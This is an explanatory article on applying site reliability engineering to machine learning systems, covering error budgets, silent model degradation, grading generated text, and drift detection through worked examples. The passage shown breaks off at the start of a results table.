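# Applying site reliability engineering to machine learning systems in production

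## What SRE is and how machine learning systems fail

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is a method of running software services in which engineers measure how well a service works for its users and compare the result with a target they set in advance. It comes from Google, where Ben Treynor Sloss took over a production team of seven engineers in 2003. In Google's *Introduction* to the subject, he describes SRE as the result of asking a software engineer to design an operations team. Google hired programmers to run its products, and they built systems to do work that administrators had often done by hand.

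A machine learning (ML) system contains a model, a component whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. For instance, a training program can take many photographs that people have marked "cat" or "not cat" and adjust the numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly match these correct answers, which are called labels. An ML system that customers depend on can fail in all the ways that other software fails, and it can also respond to every request on time but give bad answers. Engineers therefore treat model quality, which is how well the model's outputs serve their purpose, as separate from whether the service responds.

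Google's ML SRE team began in Pittsburgh, working on search advertising. Its founder, Todd Underwood, said in *SRE for ML* (2021) that he had taken the job more than twelve years earlier. Google could charge for these ads only when somebody clicked, so a model that picked poor ads cost money to run, annoyed the people searching and earned nothing. Other teams saw that the system worked and asked the engineers to do the same for their models. This led to a shared platform that ran hundreds of models for dozens of teams.

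Underwood later wrote up the approach with Cathy Chen, Kranti Parisa, Niall Richard Murphy and D. Sculley in *Reliable Machine Learning* (2022). According to their abstract for the chapter *Data Management Principles*, they took this approach because they thought ML practice was generally very poor, with most organisations improvising, and because SRE was an existing framework for running production systems that they could adapt.

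### Indicators, objectives and error budgets

A service level indicator (SLI) is a measurement of service, usually the number of good events divided by the number of all events. Somebody has to decide what "good" means. In the worked example in O'Reilly's *The Reliability Stack*, research has found that users are happy if a web page loads within two seconds, so a load of two seconds or less is good and a slower one is bad. Of 60,000 page loads in a day, 59,982 are good:

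SLI = 59,982 / 60,000 = 0.9997 = 99.97%

A service level objective (SLO) is the target that a team sets for an SLI over a stated period. The error budget is the number of failures that the SLO allows, equal to (1 − SLO) times the number of events in the period. With an SLO of 99.9%, the site's budget for that day would have been

(1 − 0.999) × 60,000 = 60 slow page loads.

It had 18, which is 30% of the budget.

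Teams do not aim for 100% reliability, because each improvement costs more than the last and users soon stop noticing. Google's *Embracing Risk* puts the cost of one increment at up to a hundred times that of the one before, and points out that a person using a phone that works 99% of the time cannot tell a 99.99% service from a 99.999% one. The failures that the target permits form a budget, and a team with budget left can take the risk that comes with every new release. Companies tend to judge developers on how fast they ship and SREs on how little breaks, so the two groups disagree about how much risk to take until they agree on a budget that settles the question.

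Thurgood (2018), *Example Error Budget Policy*, gives a sample policy for when a service has overspent its error budget in the previous four weeks. The team halts every change except security fixes and top-priority repairs until the service is back within its SLO. If a single incident used more than a fifth of the budget, the team must also write a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong and what to fix. At the traffic in the example above, four weeks would bring 1,680,000 page loads and a budget of 1,680 bad loads. A faulty release that slowed one load in a hundred would produce 600 bad loads a day and use up the budget in under three days. Google also describes less strict policies, in which a team slows its releases or rolls them back as the budget runs low.

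Stopping releases makes sense because, by Thurgood's figure, changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages. The policy assumes that a service left alone will keep behaving as it did. This assumption holds less well for ML because data drives a system's behaviour as much as code or configuration does, as Murphy and Underwood (2025) argue in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*. Thurgood's policy counts data changes as releases, but no policy can stop customers from changing what they buy.

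### The machine learning loop

*Reliable Machine Learning* explains how an ML system works through the example of YarnIt, a fictional online shop for knitting and crochet yarn. In the opening chapter, *Introduction*, the shop wants to recommend other products to a customer who is about to check out.

YarnIt starts by collecting its records of past orders. Its business staff decide what the recommendations should achieve, such as slightly more profit on each sale or slightly more frequent orders. A training pipeline, which is a chain of programs, then reads and cleans the records and fits a model to them. The model's inputs, called features, are the shopper's past purchases, the contents of the cart, the country they usually ship to, and the prices they usually pay. The output is a ranked list of products.

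Before shoppers see the list, engineers evaluate the model on a representative set of queries for which they believe they know the right answers. They do this for all traffic together and for slices, which are subsets such as one region or one type of customer. During serving, the website sends the model a query whenever a shopper looks at the cart, then displays the top results in a row underneath. It also logs the query, the products it displayed, and whether the shopper added any of them to the cart and bought them. Those logs become training data for the next model.

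Most common failures in a training pipeline could happen in any data pipeline. The chapter lists missing data, badly formatted data, software bugs, wrong settings, too few computing resources, hardware failures, and failures in coordination between machines. Many of these stop the pipeline or leave a trace in its logs. But the chapter adds that ML models can also fail silently. Suppose the order records from Canada stop arriving at YarnIt. The training run finishes normally on the remaining records, and the new model has the expected size and loads without errors. Canadian shoppers then get recommendations from a model trained without recent data on what Canadians buy.

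The golden signals, four generic measures of a service's health that SRE teams watch, would all look normal at YarnIt. They are latency (how long a response takes), traffic, errors, and saturation (how close the machines are to full load). Silent degradation is a fall in model quality that raises no error and leaves these signals unchanged. Chip Huyen (2022), in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, illustrates it with machine translation. Users see a timeout or an error page if the service returns nothing, but those who don't read French can't tell if it returns a wrong French sentence within a second.

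### How a fault spreads without an error message

The best-known account of why this happens so easily is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and eight other Google engineers (2015). They borrowed the idea of technical debt, the future maintenance work that programmers create when they move quickly. They argued that ML systems have all the technical debt of ordinary software, plus a further kind that lies in the connections between parts and can't be found by reading the code. In a mature system, the learning code may make up 5% or less of the whole, with the rest moving data in and out. Four of the problems they named matter most for reliability.

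Entanglement is the mixing of a model's inputs. If the distribution of one feature changes, the weights that training gives to all the other features may change too. Sculley and colleagues called this "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and they applied the phrase to training settings and data selection as well as to features. Suppose YarnIt's model uses both a shopper's spending last month and the number of items bought, which carry much the same information. A logging fault makes the spending figures noisy. The next training run puts less weight on spending and more on the item count, and shoppers who buy many cheap skeins begin to get recommendations meant for big spenders. Nothing crashes, because training has no correct weights to compare against and accepts any that fit the data. Average accuracy may hardly change even when the model does much worse for one group of customers.

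A model has an unstable data dependency when it takes input from another system that can change at any time. Correcting the input can do as much harm as breaking it. Sculley and colleagues describe a model fitted to a miscalibrated signal, which the signal's owners later correct. If YarnIt's delivery estimates had always run two days long, the shop's model would have learned to discount them, and after the correction it would treat every parcel as arriving two days sooner than it will. Data checks would not catch the problem, because the new values are accurate and in the right format. Compilers can trace dependencies between pieces of code, but far fewer tools do the same for data. A team can protect itself by using a frozen copy of the signal until it has vetted the new version, though this means working from stale data and maintaining several copies.

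Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the people who run the model. A team that is short of time finds the output in a log or file and uses it because it is convenient. For example, YarnIt's warehouse might use the recommendation scores to decide how much of each yarn to order. The model's developers then release a better version whose scores are twice as high. The higher scores don't affect recommendations, which depend only on the order of the scores, so the website improves, but the warehouse buys too much yarn. The developers' measurements show a success and the ordering program receives valid numbers, so neither team sees a fault. Access controls prevent this by requiring the warehouse to ask before using the scores.

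Feedback loops arise because a live model influences the data that will train its successor. In Huyen's example, a music service ranks song A slightly above song B, more people click on A because it comes first, and those clicks become evidence in the next model's training data that A is better. Engineers can study a loop inside one model and weaken it by showing some items at random. Hidden feedback loops, in which two separate systems affect each other through the outside world, are harder to deal with. In one example from Sculley and colleagues, one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them. A change to the first alters what people click on, which alters the behaviour of the second. Each system's logs contain only genuine clicks and no record of the other system. If the models update rarely, the effect builds up over months.

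The paper draws on its authors' experience and does not count how often these problems occur, though they thought them frequent enough to call for live monitoring of predictions as well as tests. Real cases fit the pattern. In one that Google engineers recount in O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, someone changed the format of the data going into a live model without updating the model to match. The service kept returning suggestions, but they were less useful, and the symptom was that users clicked on fewer of them.

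### Fifteen years of outages in one pipeline

In July 2020 Papasian and Underwood presented *How ML Breaks*, a study of outages over almost 15 years in one of the largest and oldest continuous ML pipelines at Google. They classified each outage by whether its cause was related to ML and, separately, by whether it stemmed from the system being distributed, or spread over many machines that must coordinate. For example, a scheduler that starts jobs in the wrong order is a distributed-systems failure unrelated to ML. They found that most of the outages were not specific to ML, and that more were due to the system being distributed than to ML.

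Huyen reports 96 failures, of which 60 had causes not directly related to ML, leaving 36, or 37.5%. Mary McGlohon, also of Google, summarised the same study in *Demystifying ML in Production* (2021) as 30% "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". McGlohon's ML share may be lower because "inherent" is a stricter test than "directly related". ML causes are a minority on either count. A single outage could fall under both of McGlohon's headings or neither, so the two percentages need not add up to 100. The typical causes McGlohon lists are mundane: a rollout that nobody had validated properly, overloaded servers, and an unexpected interaction between two systems.

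*Reliable Machine Learning* states the finding as a principle in its chapter on training systems: "Most Failures Will Not Be ML Failures". The *Brief Guide* likewise calls most of what goes wrong in large ML systems "basic, not subtle". These are not independent confirmations, because Underwood co-wrote both the study and the book, and the guide draws on Google's experience too.

The evidence has other limits. A very large pipeline on many machines will have more coordination failures than a model on a single server, so a small company should not expect the same proportions as Google. The record also stops in 2020, before chatbots built on large language models came into mass use. Finally, the study includes only outages that somebody noticed. Silent degradation is hard to notice, so the count probably understates ML-specific failures by an unknown amount. Huyen expects the share of ML-specific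 failures to rise as the ordinary tools mature, and considers them more dangerous than other failures because they are harder to detect and fix.

Papasian and Underwood classified failures by cause, and a failure with an ordinary cause can still show up as bad predictions. One non-ML cause that Huyen mentions is a pipeline that joined data from several sources incorrectly, an ordinary programming error that can leave a model training on wrong records. McGlohon's slides describe the effects of such a fault on a platform with no safeguards. The serving system receives bad models or no new ones, predictions get worse, and users eventually lose trust. A team that took the principle to mean that the golden signals were enough would miss many of the failures the study classed as ordinary.

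## Setting reliability targets for a model

YarnIt needs targets for its recommendations as well as its machines, because the golden signals miss silent degradation. Under the procedure in the opening chapter of O'Reilly's *Reliable Machine Learning*, the shop sets separate SLOs for the model server, the training pipeline and the website that uses the model, then adds SLOs for model quality.

For serving, YarnIt can count failed requests, as any web service would. For training, it can measure throughput, such as examples processed per second, and require that 95% of training runs finish within a set time. On the website, it can count the recommendations displayed and the successful calls to the model server. The website's count may differ from the server's own error rate, because the server doesn't log requests that never reach it.

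YarnIt could meet all these targets while recommending yarn that shoppers don't want, so its quality SLOs are based on the model's purpose. The book suggests using click-through rate (the share of recommendations that shoppers click) and the revenue attributable to the model. It advises measuring such metrics over longer periods and tracking revenue by slice as well as in total.

Click-through rate needs some adapting before it can serve as an SLI, because a recommendation that goes unclicked is not a failure. If shoppers click on 4% of recommendations, YarnIt could set a floor of 3.5% and count the days on which each region stays above it. But if Canadian shoppers see only 1,000 recommendations a day, the daily rate will range from about 2.8% to 5.2% by chance, even with a true rate of 4%. It will drop below the floor about one day in five with nothing wrong. Measuring over four weeks narrows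 the range to between 3.8% and 4.2%, but YarnIt then waits longer to learn of a real problem.

### Catching up after an outage

A web server can work normally as soon as it restarts, but a training pipeline must first work through the data that piled up while it was down. In Resilience in Action's *Oversize Coffee Mugs, SLOs, and ML with Todd Underwood*, a podcast from 2021, Underwood said that an 8-hour outage might take anywhere from 16 to 200 hours to catch up. The reason is spare capacity. If data arrives at a rate L (the load) and the outage lasts T hours, the backlog is L × T. After the restart, the pipeline processes data at its full capacity C while new data keeps arriving, so the backlog shrinks at a rate of C − L:

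catch-up time = L × T / (C − L) = T / (C/L − 1)

Catching up takes 8 / 0.5 = 16 hours if capacity is 1.5 times the load, and 8 / 0.04 = 200 hours if it is 1.04 times the load. These match the two ends of Underwood's range.

The same formula shows how long an outage a team can tolerate. Suppose YarnIt's training data must be current again within 24 hours of the start of an outage. With 50% spare capacity, the outage itself can last 8 hours, but with 4% it can last only 55 minutes. Underwood described teams that thought they could tolerate a four-hour outage but had not counted recovery time. Chen and colleagues make the same point in a heading of their training chapter, "Outages Include Recovery".

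Adding machines after the outage does not always help. Other teams may be using the spare machines, and some kinds of training go wrong if they run too fast. When many machines update the same stored values, the updates can queue. Two machines may then read the same out-of-date value and both correct it, so the value overshoots. Both later correct it back, and the value keeps swinging around the right answer. McGlohon recommends provisioning for recovery in advance, deciding which workloads come first, and letting an overloaded pipeline limit the new work it accepts.

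How much spare capacity to buy depends on what a stale model costs. Underwood's example is payment fraud. When criminals invent a new kind of fraud, they can use it until a model that has learned to recognise it goes live. If a new scheme steals $2,000 an hour (an invented figure), a pipeline eight hours behind costs an extra $16,000, which the company can compare with the price of more machines. Underwood recommends a throughput SLO that keeps up with the expected number of transactions. The target has to hold at the busiest time of day, not just on average over the day, because fraudsters notice if a company is slow to catch new schemes between 2 and 4 p.m. and launch them then.

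### Measuring the quality of generated text

Fraud often comes to light later, when a customer disputes a payment. A written answer may leave no such record, so somebody has to grade a sample. Suppose a service answers 1,000,000 questions a month, with an SLO that 97% of the answers are acceptable. Its error budget is

(1 − 0.97) × 1,000,000 = 30,000 bad answers.

If people grade 2,000 answers chosen at random and find 97% acceptable, the 95% margin of error is

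1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 2,000) = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points.

The month may have had anywhere from 22,500 to 37,500 bad answers, so the team cannot tell whether it stayed within budget. It needs to grade about 2,500 answers to detect a fall to 96%, using a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and catches a fall of that size 80% of the time. Comparing one month's sample with another's takes about 5,300 answers from each month, because both samples contain chance error.

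Each slice needs its own sample, so ten regions would take 25,000 graded answers. A model can also get worse on subjects too narrow for a team to think of measuring separately. In TechTarget's *Site reliability engineers weigh MLOps vs. LLMOps*, a report from a 2025 SRE conference, Murphy observed that a language model can go wrong on the Schleswig-Holstein question of the 1850s and still answer well about pancakes. If one question in 10,000 concerns a subject, a sample of 2,500 will probably contain none.

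To save labour, many teams use a second language model as a grader. Suppose the grader catches 95% of bad answers but also wrongly flags 2% of good ones. When 3% of answers are really bad, it reports

0.95 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.97 = 0.0479, or 4.8%.

A service that is meeting its target now seems to have 47,900 bad answers against a budget of 30,000. Two in five of the flagged answers are fine. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader tends to make weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. A strong model produces so many good answers that even a grader with a low false-alarm rate wrongly flags many of them.

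A team that knows the grader's error rates can work backwards to the truth. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form needed here:

true failure rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.0479 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.03, or 3%.

The grader's error rates come from a calibration set, a batch of answers that both people and the grader have judged. If the set contains 500 good answers and the grader flags 10 of them, the false-alarm rate is 2%, plus or minus 1.2 points. By the formula Lee and colleagues use, the corrected failure rate is then uncertain by about 1.3 points, even if the grader reads all million answers. With 2,000 good answers in the set, the margin falls to about 0.6 points, which is little better than the margin from having people grade 2,000 answers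 directly.

The saving comes from reusing the calibration. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that one calibration can in principle work for several models if the grader has the same error rates on all of them. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak. If a grader catches 60% of bad answers and flags 40% of good ones, the correction divides by 0.2, which multiplies any error in the reported rate by five.

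Even a good grader may be too inaccurate for a tight target. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. That 3.2% false-alarm rate would by itself exceed the 3% failure rate the example SLO allows.

Uncorrected scores are still useful for detecting change. As long as the grader's error rates hold steady, a real rise in bad answers from 3% to 4% moves the uncorrected score from 4.8% to 5.7%. A team can set its alarms on the uncorrected score and use the corrected one for the error budget.

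### When the error budget runs out

The release freeze in Thurgood's sample policy carries a risk even for ordinary software. Google Cloud (2018) warned that developers may keep writing features during a freeze and that the accumulated changes then cause a series of broken releases.

With a model, a freeze may also fail to stop the damage. Underwood (2022), in *SRE and ML*, lists three possible reasons why quality falls: somebody changed the model's definition, a new model learned from broken data, or the model is old and the world has changed. A freeze prevents further faults of the first two kinds but lets an old model keep getting worse. If a model starts with 98% acceptable answers and loses half a point a month, it falls to a 97% target after two months with no releases. The remedy is to retrain it, but Thurgood's freeze would block retraining because it is a change. A team could classify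 the retraining as a top-priority repair, which the policy exempts, but the team would then have no rule for telling a safe retraining from a risky one.

The right response depends on the cause. If a release caused the fall, the team can roll back to the previous model. Rolling back won't help if customers' tastes have changed, because the previous model learned from even older data. Retraining on recent data helps in that case, but it makes things worse if the recent data is broken. Retraining can also be slow. Murphy points out that training a large language model takes weeks or months, and a company that rents its model from a provider usually cannot retrain it at all. Such a company can't count on a freeze either, since the provider may change the model without its customers knowing.

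When nobody knows the cause, a team can fall back to a simpler system. YarnIt could show every shopper its best-selling yarns, which would be less useful than good recommendations but better than bad ones. It could also hide recommendations only in Canada and keep their benefit everywhere else, but the team must have measured quality by slice to know where to hide them.

A team can still use an error budget to decide when engineers should stop adding features and work on quality. For a model, the freeze should cover new features and experiments, but not a retraining that has passed the team's usual release checks.

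### Who decides what is good enough

Somebody has to choose the 97% target because, according to the O'Reilly book, there is no objective measure of "good enough" for model quality. Suppose YarnIt gives poor recommendations to people who buy needles but no yarn. If it has always done so, the shop has found an opportunity to improve the model, but if the problem began yesterday, it may be an urgent incident. According to the book, product and business leaders should choose the real-world metrics that define success, and ML engineers and SREs then work out which measures of quality track those metrics most closely.

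In 2021 Underwood told Resilience in Action that Google, too, had no general way to tell whether a given model was good. Its SREs could check that data was available and that training had produced a valid model, and a model's owners could devise metrics for its particular task.

A team can avoid choosing an absolute figure by comparing the model with its own past performance. DZone's *Building SRE Error Budgets for AI ML Workloads* suggests an SLO of at least 92% of baseline accuracy over seven days. This target is looser than it sounds, because a model with a baseline of 97% could fall to 89.2% and still pass. In the example above, that drop would increase bad answers from 30,000 to about 108,000 a month.

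Customers may also accept less reliability than engineers expect. In Google's *The One With AI and Todd Underwood* (2025), Underwood, by then head of reliability at the AI company Anthropic, said that many users would give up one and a half or two "nines" of reliability for double the request quota. Each nine lost, as in going from 99.9% to 99%, means ten times as many failures, so these users would accept about 30 to 100 times as many. He was talking about failed requests, and users may be less tolerant of wrong answers.

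People also disagree over who should be responsible for meeting the target. In 2021 Underwood thought that quality metrics belonged mostly to model owners. He described a team of 12 or 13 SREs who ran thousands of models for hundreds of other teams and couldn't know what each model was for. In his 2022 slides he added that SREs dislike being responsible for metrics they cannot control, but he also called quality the only true end-to-end SLI for ML. In 2025 he criticised SREs who treat quality as somebody else's problem. He argued that if a fraud model marks every payment as fraudulent, the payment system might as well be down.

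Infrastructure faults often show up first as poor quality. *Observability for LLMs* (Munaf, 2026) gives an example from the point of view of an SRE at TikTok. Memory fills up on the processors that run a language model, so fewer reference documents fit into the model's input and more answers stop before they are complete. Users complain even though the error rate stays normal.

Underwood goes too far, however, in calling quality the only SLO that ML reliability teams can have. Quality figures come from samples and often arrive late, and events outside the model can change them. In TechTarget's *SREs map uncharted territory with LLMOps* (2025), Brendan Burns of Microsoft said that an outage anywhere in its Azure cloud lowered users' ratings of the Azure Copilot assistant, because people were "a little bit grumpy". A team still needs SLOs for serving and training so that it can notice a fault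 within minutes and find where it is.

Underwood has a simple rule for deciding who should fix a bad model. If the model is new and has never worked, its developers fix it. If it worked for weeks without anyone changing it, then went bad at the same time as five other models, the infrastructure is probably at fault. The rule doesn't account for changes in the world, which can also degrade many models at once, as the pandemic did in 2020, or for a single model that declines slowly.

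### Proposals for language models and agents

Many of the SLOs that engineers have published for language models still measure only the service. Griffith and Furino (2025), in *Dashboards & Dragons*, gave examples from the financial data company Bloomberg. One requires the first piece of a response to arrive within 500 milliseconds for 99.9% of requests. Another requires more than 99.9% of requests to finish without a server error. Griffith and Furino named correctness as a key issue but gave no SLO for it. The example in *SLOs*, OpenSearch's documentation for a monitoring tool, likewise counts calls to a generative model that return no error. Under such a target, a fluent wrong answer counts as a good event. Munaf does track a quality score, but lists a drop in it as something to watch rather than a problem that calls for a page or a quick investigation, which is reasonable if the score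 comes from a small sample.

Murphy's suggestions need less grading. A company can write a set of must-pass tests, which are questions the system has to answer properly before a release. It can also count how often users rephrase a question. The tests give a clear result but cover only the cases that somebody thought of. The count covers all traffic and needs no grader, but it misses wrong answers that users believe, because those users have no reason to ask again.

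*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sets a separate error budget for each use of a model and weights failures by severity. A critical failure counts as 3, a high one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. A customer service chatbot may have a weighted total of up to 5 per 1,000 requests, which allows one critical and one high failure, or ten low ones. This budget is much stricter than a 97% SLO, which allows 30 failures of any kind, and it is harder to measure. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of good answers would produce about 20 false alarms per 1,000 requests. If each counted as a medium failure, they would total 20, four times the budget.

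*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) presents a formal language for writing service agreements for agents, which are programs that let a language model choose and carry out actions. Each metric includes a value for its uncertainty, and a drift metric subtracts the average over one period from the average over the next. This drift metric would catch a sudden drop in quality but could miss a slow one, because an alarm set at 1 point would never go off if quality fell by 0.2 points each period. Jouneaux and Cabot also found no agreement on what quality means for an agent, and some of the characteristics they list, such as creativity, have no precise metric yet.

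*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies the error budget to an agent's decisions and uses the remaining budget to decide how much the agent may do alone. With an SLO of 98%, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions may get 200 wrong. As it approaches that number, its operators could require a person to approve each refund or purchase. This avoids the main weakness of a release freeze, which does not limit the harm from a model that gets worse without anyone changing it. Telukunta and colleagues say they have run such mechanisms in production, but their three studies examine published failures, available tools and public deployments, and do not test whether adjusting autonomy reduces bad decisions.

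## Detecting drift and silent degradation

Suppose shoppers used to click on 4% of YarnIt's recommendations and now click on 3%, while the golden signals look normal. The team knows from its quality SLO that something is wrong, but four causes could produce the same drop, and each needs a different fix.

### Four causes that look alike

Data drift is a change over time in the distribution of a model's inputs. A television programme about knitting might send YarnIt thousands of beginners, and the model has learned little about what beginners buy. To confirm the drift, the team compares this month's inputs with last month's, then checks the change against a separate record, such as the payment company's list of sales. If both contain more small orders, the customers really have changed.

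Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. The O'Reilly book gives the example of face masks, whose importance and meaning changed in most of the world between 2019 and 2020. It classifies this as data drift, but a change in meaning is also concept drift. At YarnIt, shoppers with cotton yarn in their carts might lose interest in dishcloth patterns and start looking for mask patterns. The team can't detect this from the inputs alone. It needs labels, in this case clicks, to compare how shoppers with similar carts responded before and after the change.

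Training-serving skew is a difference between how the training pipeline and the live service prepare data. YarnIt's training pipeline might add up spending over the last calendar month while its website uses the last 30 days. Sculley and colleagues mention a feature that was unavailable in production, so engineers had to use two substitutes in live queries. Engineers can check for skew by running one customer's raw records through both programs and comparing the results, which should be identical. Comparing this month's live data with last month's won't find skew that has been present since launch.

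A broken data feed supplies missing, stale or wrong values. In another example from Sculley and colleagues, a company changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new ones as features. The model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products, and a year later somebody deletes the code that fills them in. Engineers can find such faults by counting rows and missing values after each pipeline step and checking the age of the newest record.

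A change in the population and a broken data feed can produce exactly the same inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or mismatched identifiers may have stopped the pipeline from matching some users to their activity, so it records zero for people who listen every day and have no plans to leave. Retraining on false zeros would make the model worse, so it makes sense to check the feed first, especially as counting rows takes much less work than collecting labels.

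### From cheap monitors to expensive ones

O'Reilly's book divides monitoring into three layers, each harder to build than the last. The first covers the golden signals and simple checks such as whether new data is arriving. The second consists of generic checks that require no knowledge of what the model does, such as whether a new model is about the expected size and loads without errors. A team can also check the model's age, because a server will keep using an old model after the training pipeline has stopped producing new ones. The third layer is model quality, which requires an understanding of the product to monitor. Weichbrodt (2023), a consultant who has run more than 30 models in production, recommended that SREs follow the same order, setting up the golden signals first and then adding ML monitoring with the tools the team already has.

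Sculley and colleagues proposed three monitors that take less work than a full measurement of quality. One is prediction bias, the gap between a model's average prediction and the average outcome. Suppose YarnIt displays 100,000 recommendations over ten days and the model's click probabilities add up to 4,000. Shoppers click 3,950 times, a difference that chance could easily explain. But in Canada the model predicted 400 clicks and got 250, while everywhere else it predicted 3,600 and got 3,700. The two errors nearly cancel in the total, so the team has to compute prediction bias separately for slices of the data, such as countries. Low bias doesn't prove that a model is good, since a model that gave every recommendation a 4% chance of a click would have the same overall bias. Sculley and colleagues still found the measure surprisingly useful, particularly for noticing sudden changes in the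 world.

Another safeguard is a limit on automated actions. If a fraud model normally blocks 0.5% of payments, the company might set a limit of 3% that triggers an alert and an investigation by a person. This needs no labels and would quickly stop a model that had begun to block everything. The limit has to be loose enough that a busy holiday doesn't trigger it, so it won't catch a slow decline.

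The third monitor applies to upstream producers, the systems that supply the model's data. They should have their own SLOs that reflect what the model needs. If an SLO requires 99% of order records to arrive on time and New Zealand accounts for 0.5% of YarnIt's orders, the producer could lose every New Zealand record and still meet the SLO. A separate target for each country would catch the loss. Sculley and colleagues also wanted upstream alerts sent to the people and programs that control the ML system, and alerts about the ML system's own failures sent to whoever uses its output.

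### Measuring drift

A common way to look for drift is to compare the distribution of each feature in live traffic with its distribution in the training data. Baier and Dragiev, in *Challenges in Live Monitoring of Machine Learning Systems*, outline a monitoring scheme of this kind. The population stability index (PSI) reduces the comparison to one number. The team divides a feature into bins and adds up, over all the bins,

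(live share − training share) × ln(live share / training share)

Suppose 50% of the shoppers in YarnIt's training data spent under $20 last month, 30% spent $20 to $50, and 20% spent more. In live traffic the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The three terms are

(0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022

(0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30 / 0.30) = 0

(0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041

and the index is 0.063, below the customary warning level of 0.1. No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. An empty bin makes the index infinite or undefined, and teams usually merge it with its neighbour.

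The 0.1 level is a rule of thumb that doesn't account for sample size. With ten bins and only 100 live examples, chance alone produces an index of about 0.09 on average. Significance tests are too sensitive when the sample is large. With a million live examples, a test will flag a bin whose share has moved from 50% to 50.2%, which is unlikely to matter.

A more basic problem is that the index measures inputs, and a team cares about outputs. Suppose YarnIt also has a model that predicts whether a shopper will buy again within a month, and it is right for 90% of shoppers in each spending band. A rival then starts selling cheap yarn. The mix of YarnIt's shoppers stays at 50/30/20, but many of the low spenders no longer come back, and accuracy in that band falls to 60%. Overall accuracy is now

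0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.75, or 75%,

and the index is exactly zero. This is concept drift. Now suppose instead that the rival never appears but the mix of shoppers changes to 20/30/50. The index jumps to 0.55, more than five times the warning level, and accuracy remains 90% because the model works equally well in every band.

The size of a data fault is also a poor guide to the harm it does. Leest and colleagues point out that a failed join can wipe out a whole group of columns with little effect on a model, while a short delay in one important feature can do serious damage.

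### When labels are late or missing

Labels can take minutes to arrive, as when YarnIt records whether a shopper clicked, or months, as when a bank waits to see whether a borrower defaults. Some never arrive because the system's own action prevented the outcome, a problem practitioners described to Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025). If a fraud model blocks a payment, for example, the company may never learn whether it was legitimate. To get some of these labels, the company can let a small random share of suspicious payments through, but this allows some fraud.

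While waiting for true labels, a team can watch proxy signals, such as the share of payments the model flags or the number of customers who complain. A proxy is useful only if it changes when the model's quality changes. To check this, the team can keep a sample of cases that the proxy flagged and cases it didn't, then compare them with the true labels once those arrive. The unflagged cases show what the proxy misses.

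People can also grade a random sample, though the sample's size limits what they can detect. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) gets more from a small number of true labels by combining them with many machine-made ones. The true labels correct for errors in the machine-made ones, as a calibration set corrects an imperfect grader's score.

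A third approach uses the model's own confidence. If a model gives 600 predictions a 95% chance of being right and 400 a 70% chance, its expected accuracy is

(600 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.70) / 1,000 = 0.85, or 85%.

This works only if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that predictions with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, warn that deep learning models tend to be overconfident, often more so when some classes are rare, so their tool, MOVAL, calibrates each class separately. In fraud detection, a single correction for all payments would mostly reflect the legitimate ones, because they vastly outnumber the fraudulent ones.

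Calibration on old data doesn't protect against concept drift. When the rival opened, YarnIt's inputs didn't change, so the model's confidence wouldn't have changed either. The estimate would still have been 90% when the true figure was 75%.

Other researchers try to detect harmful shifts without estimating accuracy. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a monitor designed to raise an alarm only for shifts that make a model perform worse. Its guarantee also depends on assumptions about how the data has changed.

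### Estimating accuracy by reweighting old data

Importance weighting is a label-free method that Leest and colleagues tested in their 2026 paper. "Label-free" means that it needs no current labels, though it does need old ones. It has four steps:

1. Take a reference batch, a set of past examples with known labels.
2. Take a batch of current examples without labels.
3. Give each reference example a weight equal to how common its features are now divided by how common they were in the reference batch.
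4. Compute the model's accuracy, or another measure, on the weighted reference examples.

Suppose a YarnIt model is right for 95% of low spenders, 90% of middling ones and 70% of high spenders. With the old mix of 50/30/20, its accuracy is 88.5%. If the mix moves to 40/30/30, the weights are 0.8, 1 and 1.5, and the estimate becomes

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.70 = 0.86, or 86%.

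Unlike the PSI, which was a reassuring 0.063 for the same shift, this gives the team a figure it can compare with its SLO.

The method assumes that examples with the same recorded features still have the same chance of each outcome. Leest and colleagues tested what happens when that is false, using the music service's model. In one scenario they increased the share of inactive users. In another they imitated a failed join by setting the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero. A mixed scenario combined the two. They estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. They also tried optimal transport, which makes the opposite assumption, that only the recorded features have changed. It matches current examples to past ones and carries over the old labels. The table gives the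 average error of each estimate over 30 runs.

| Scenario | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
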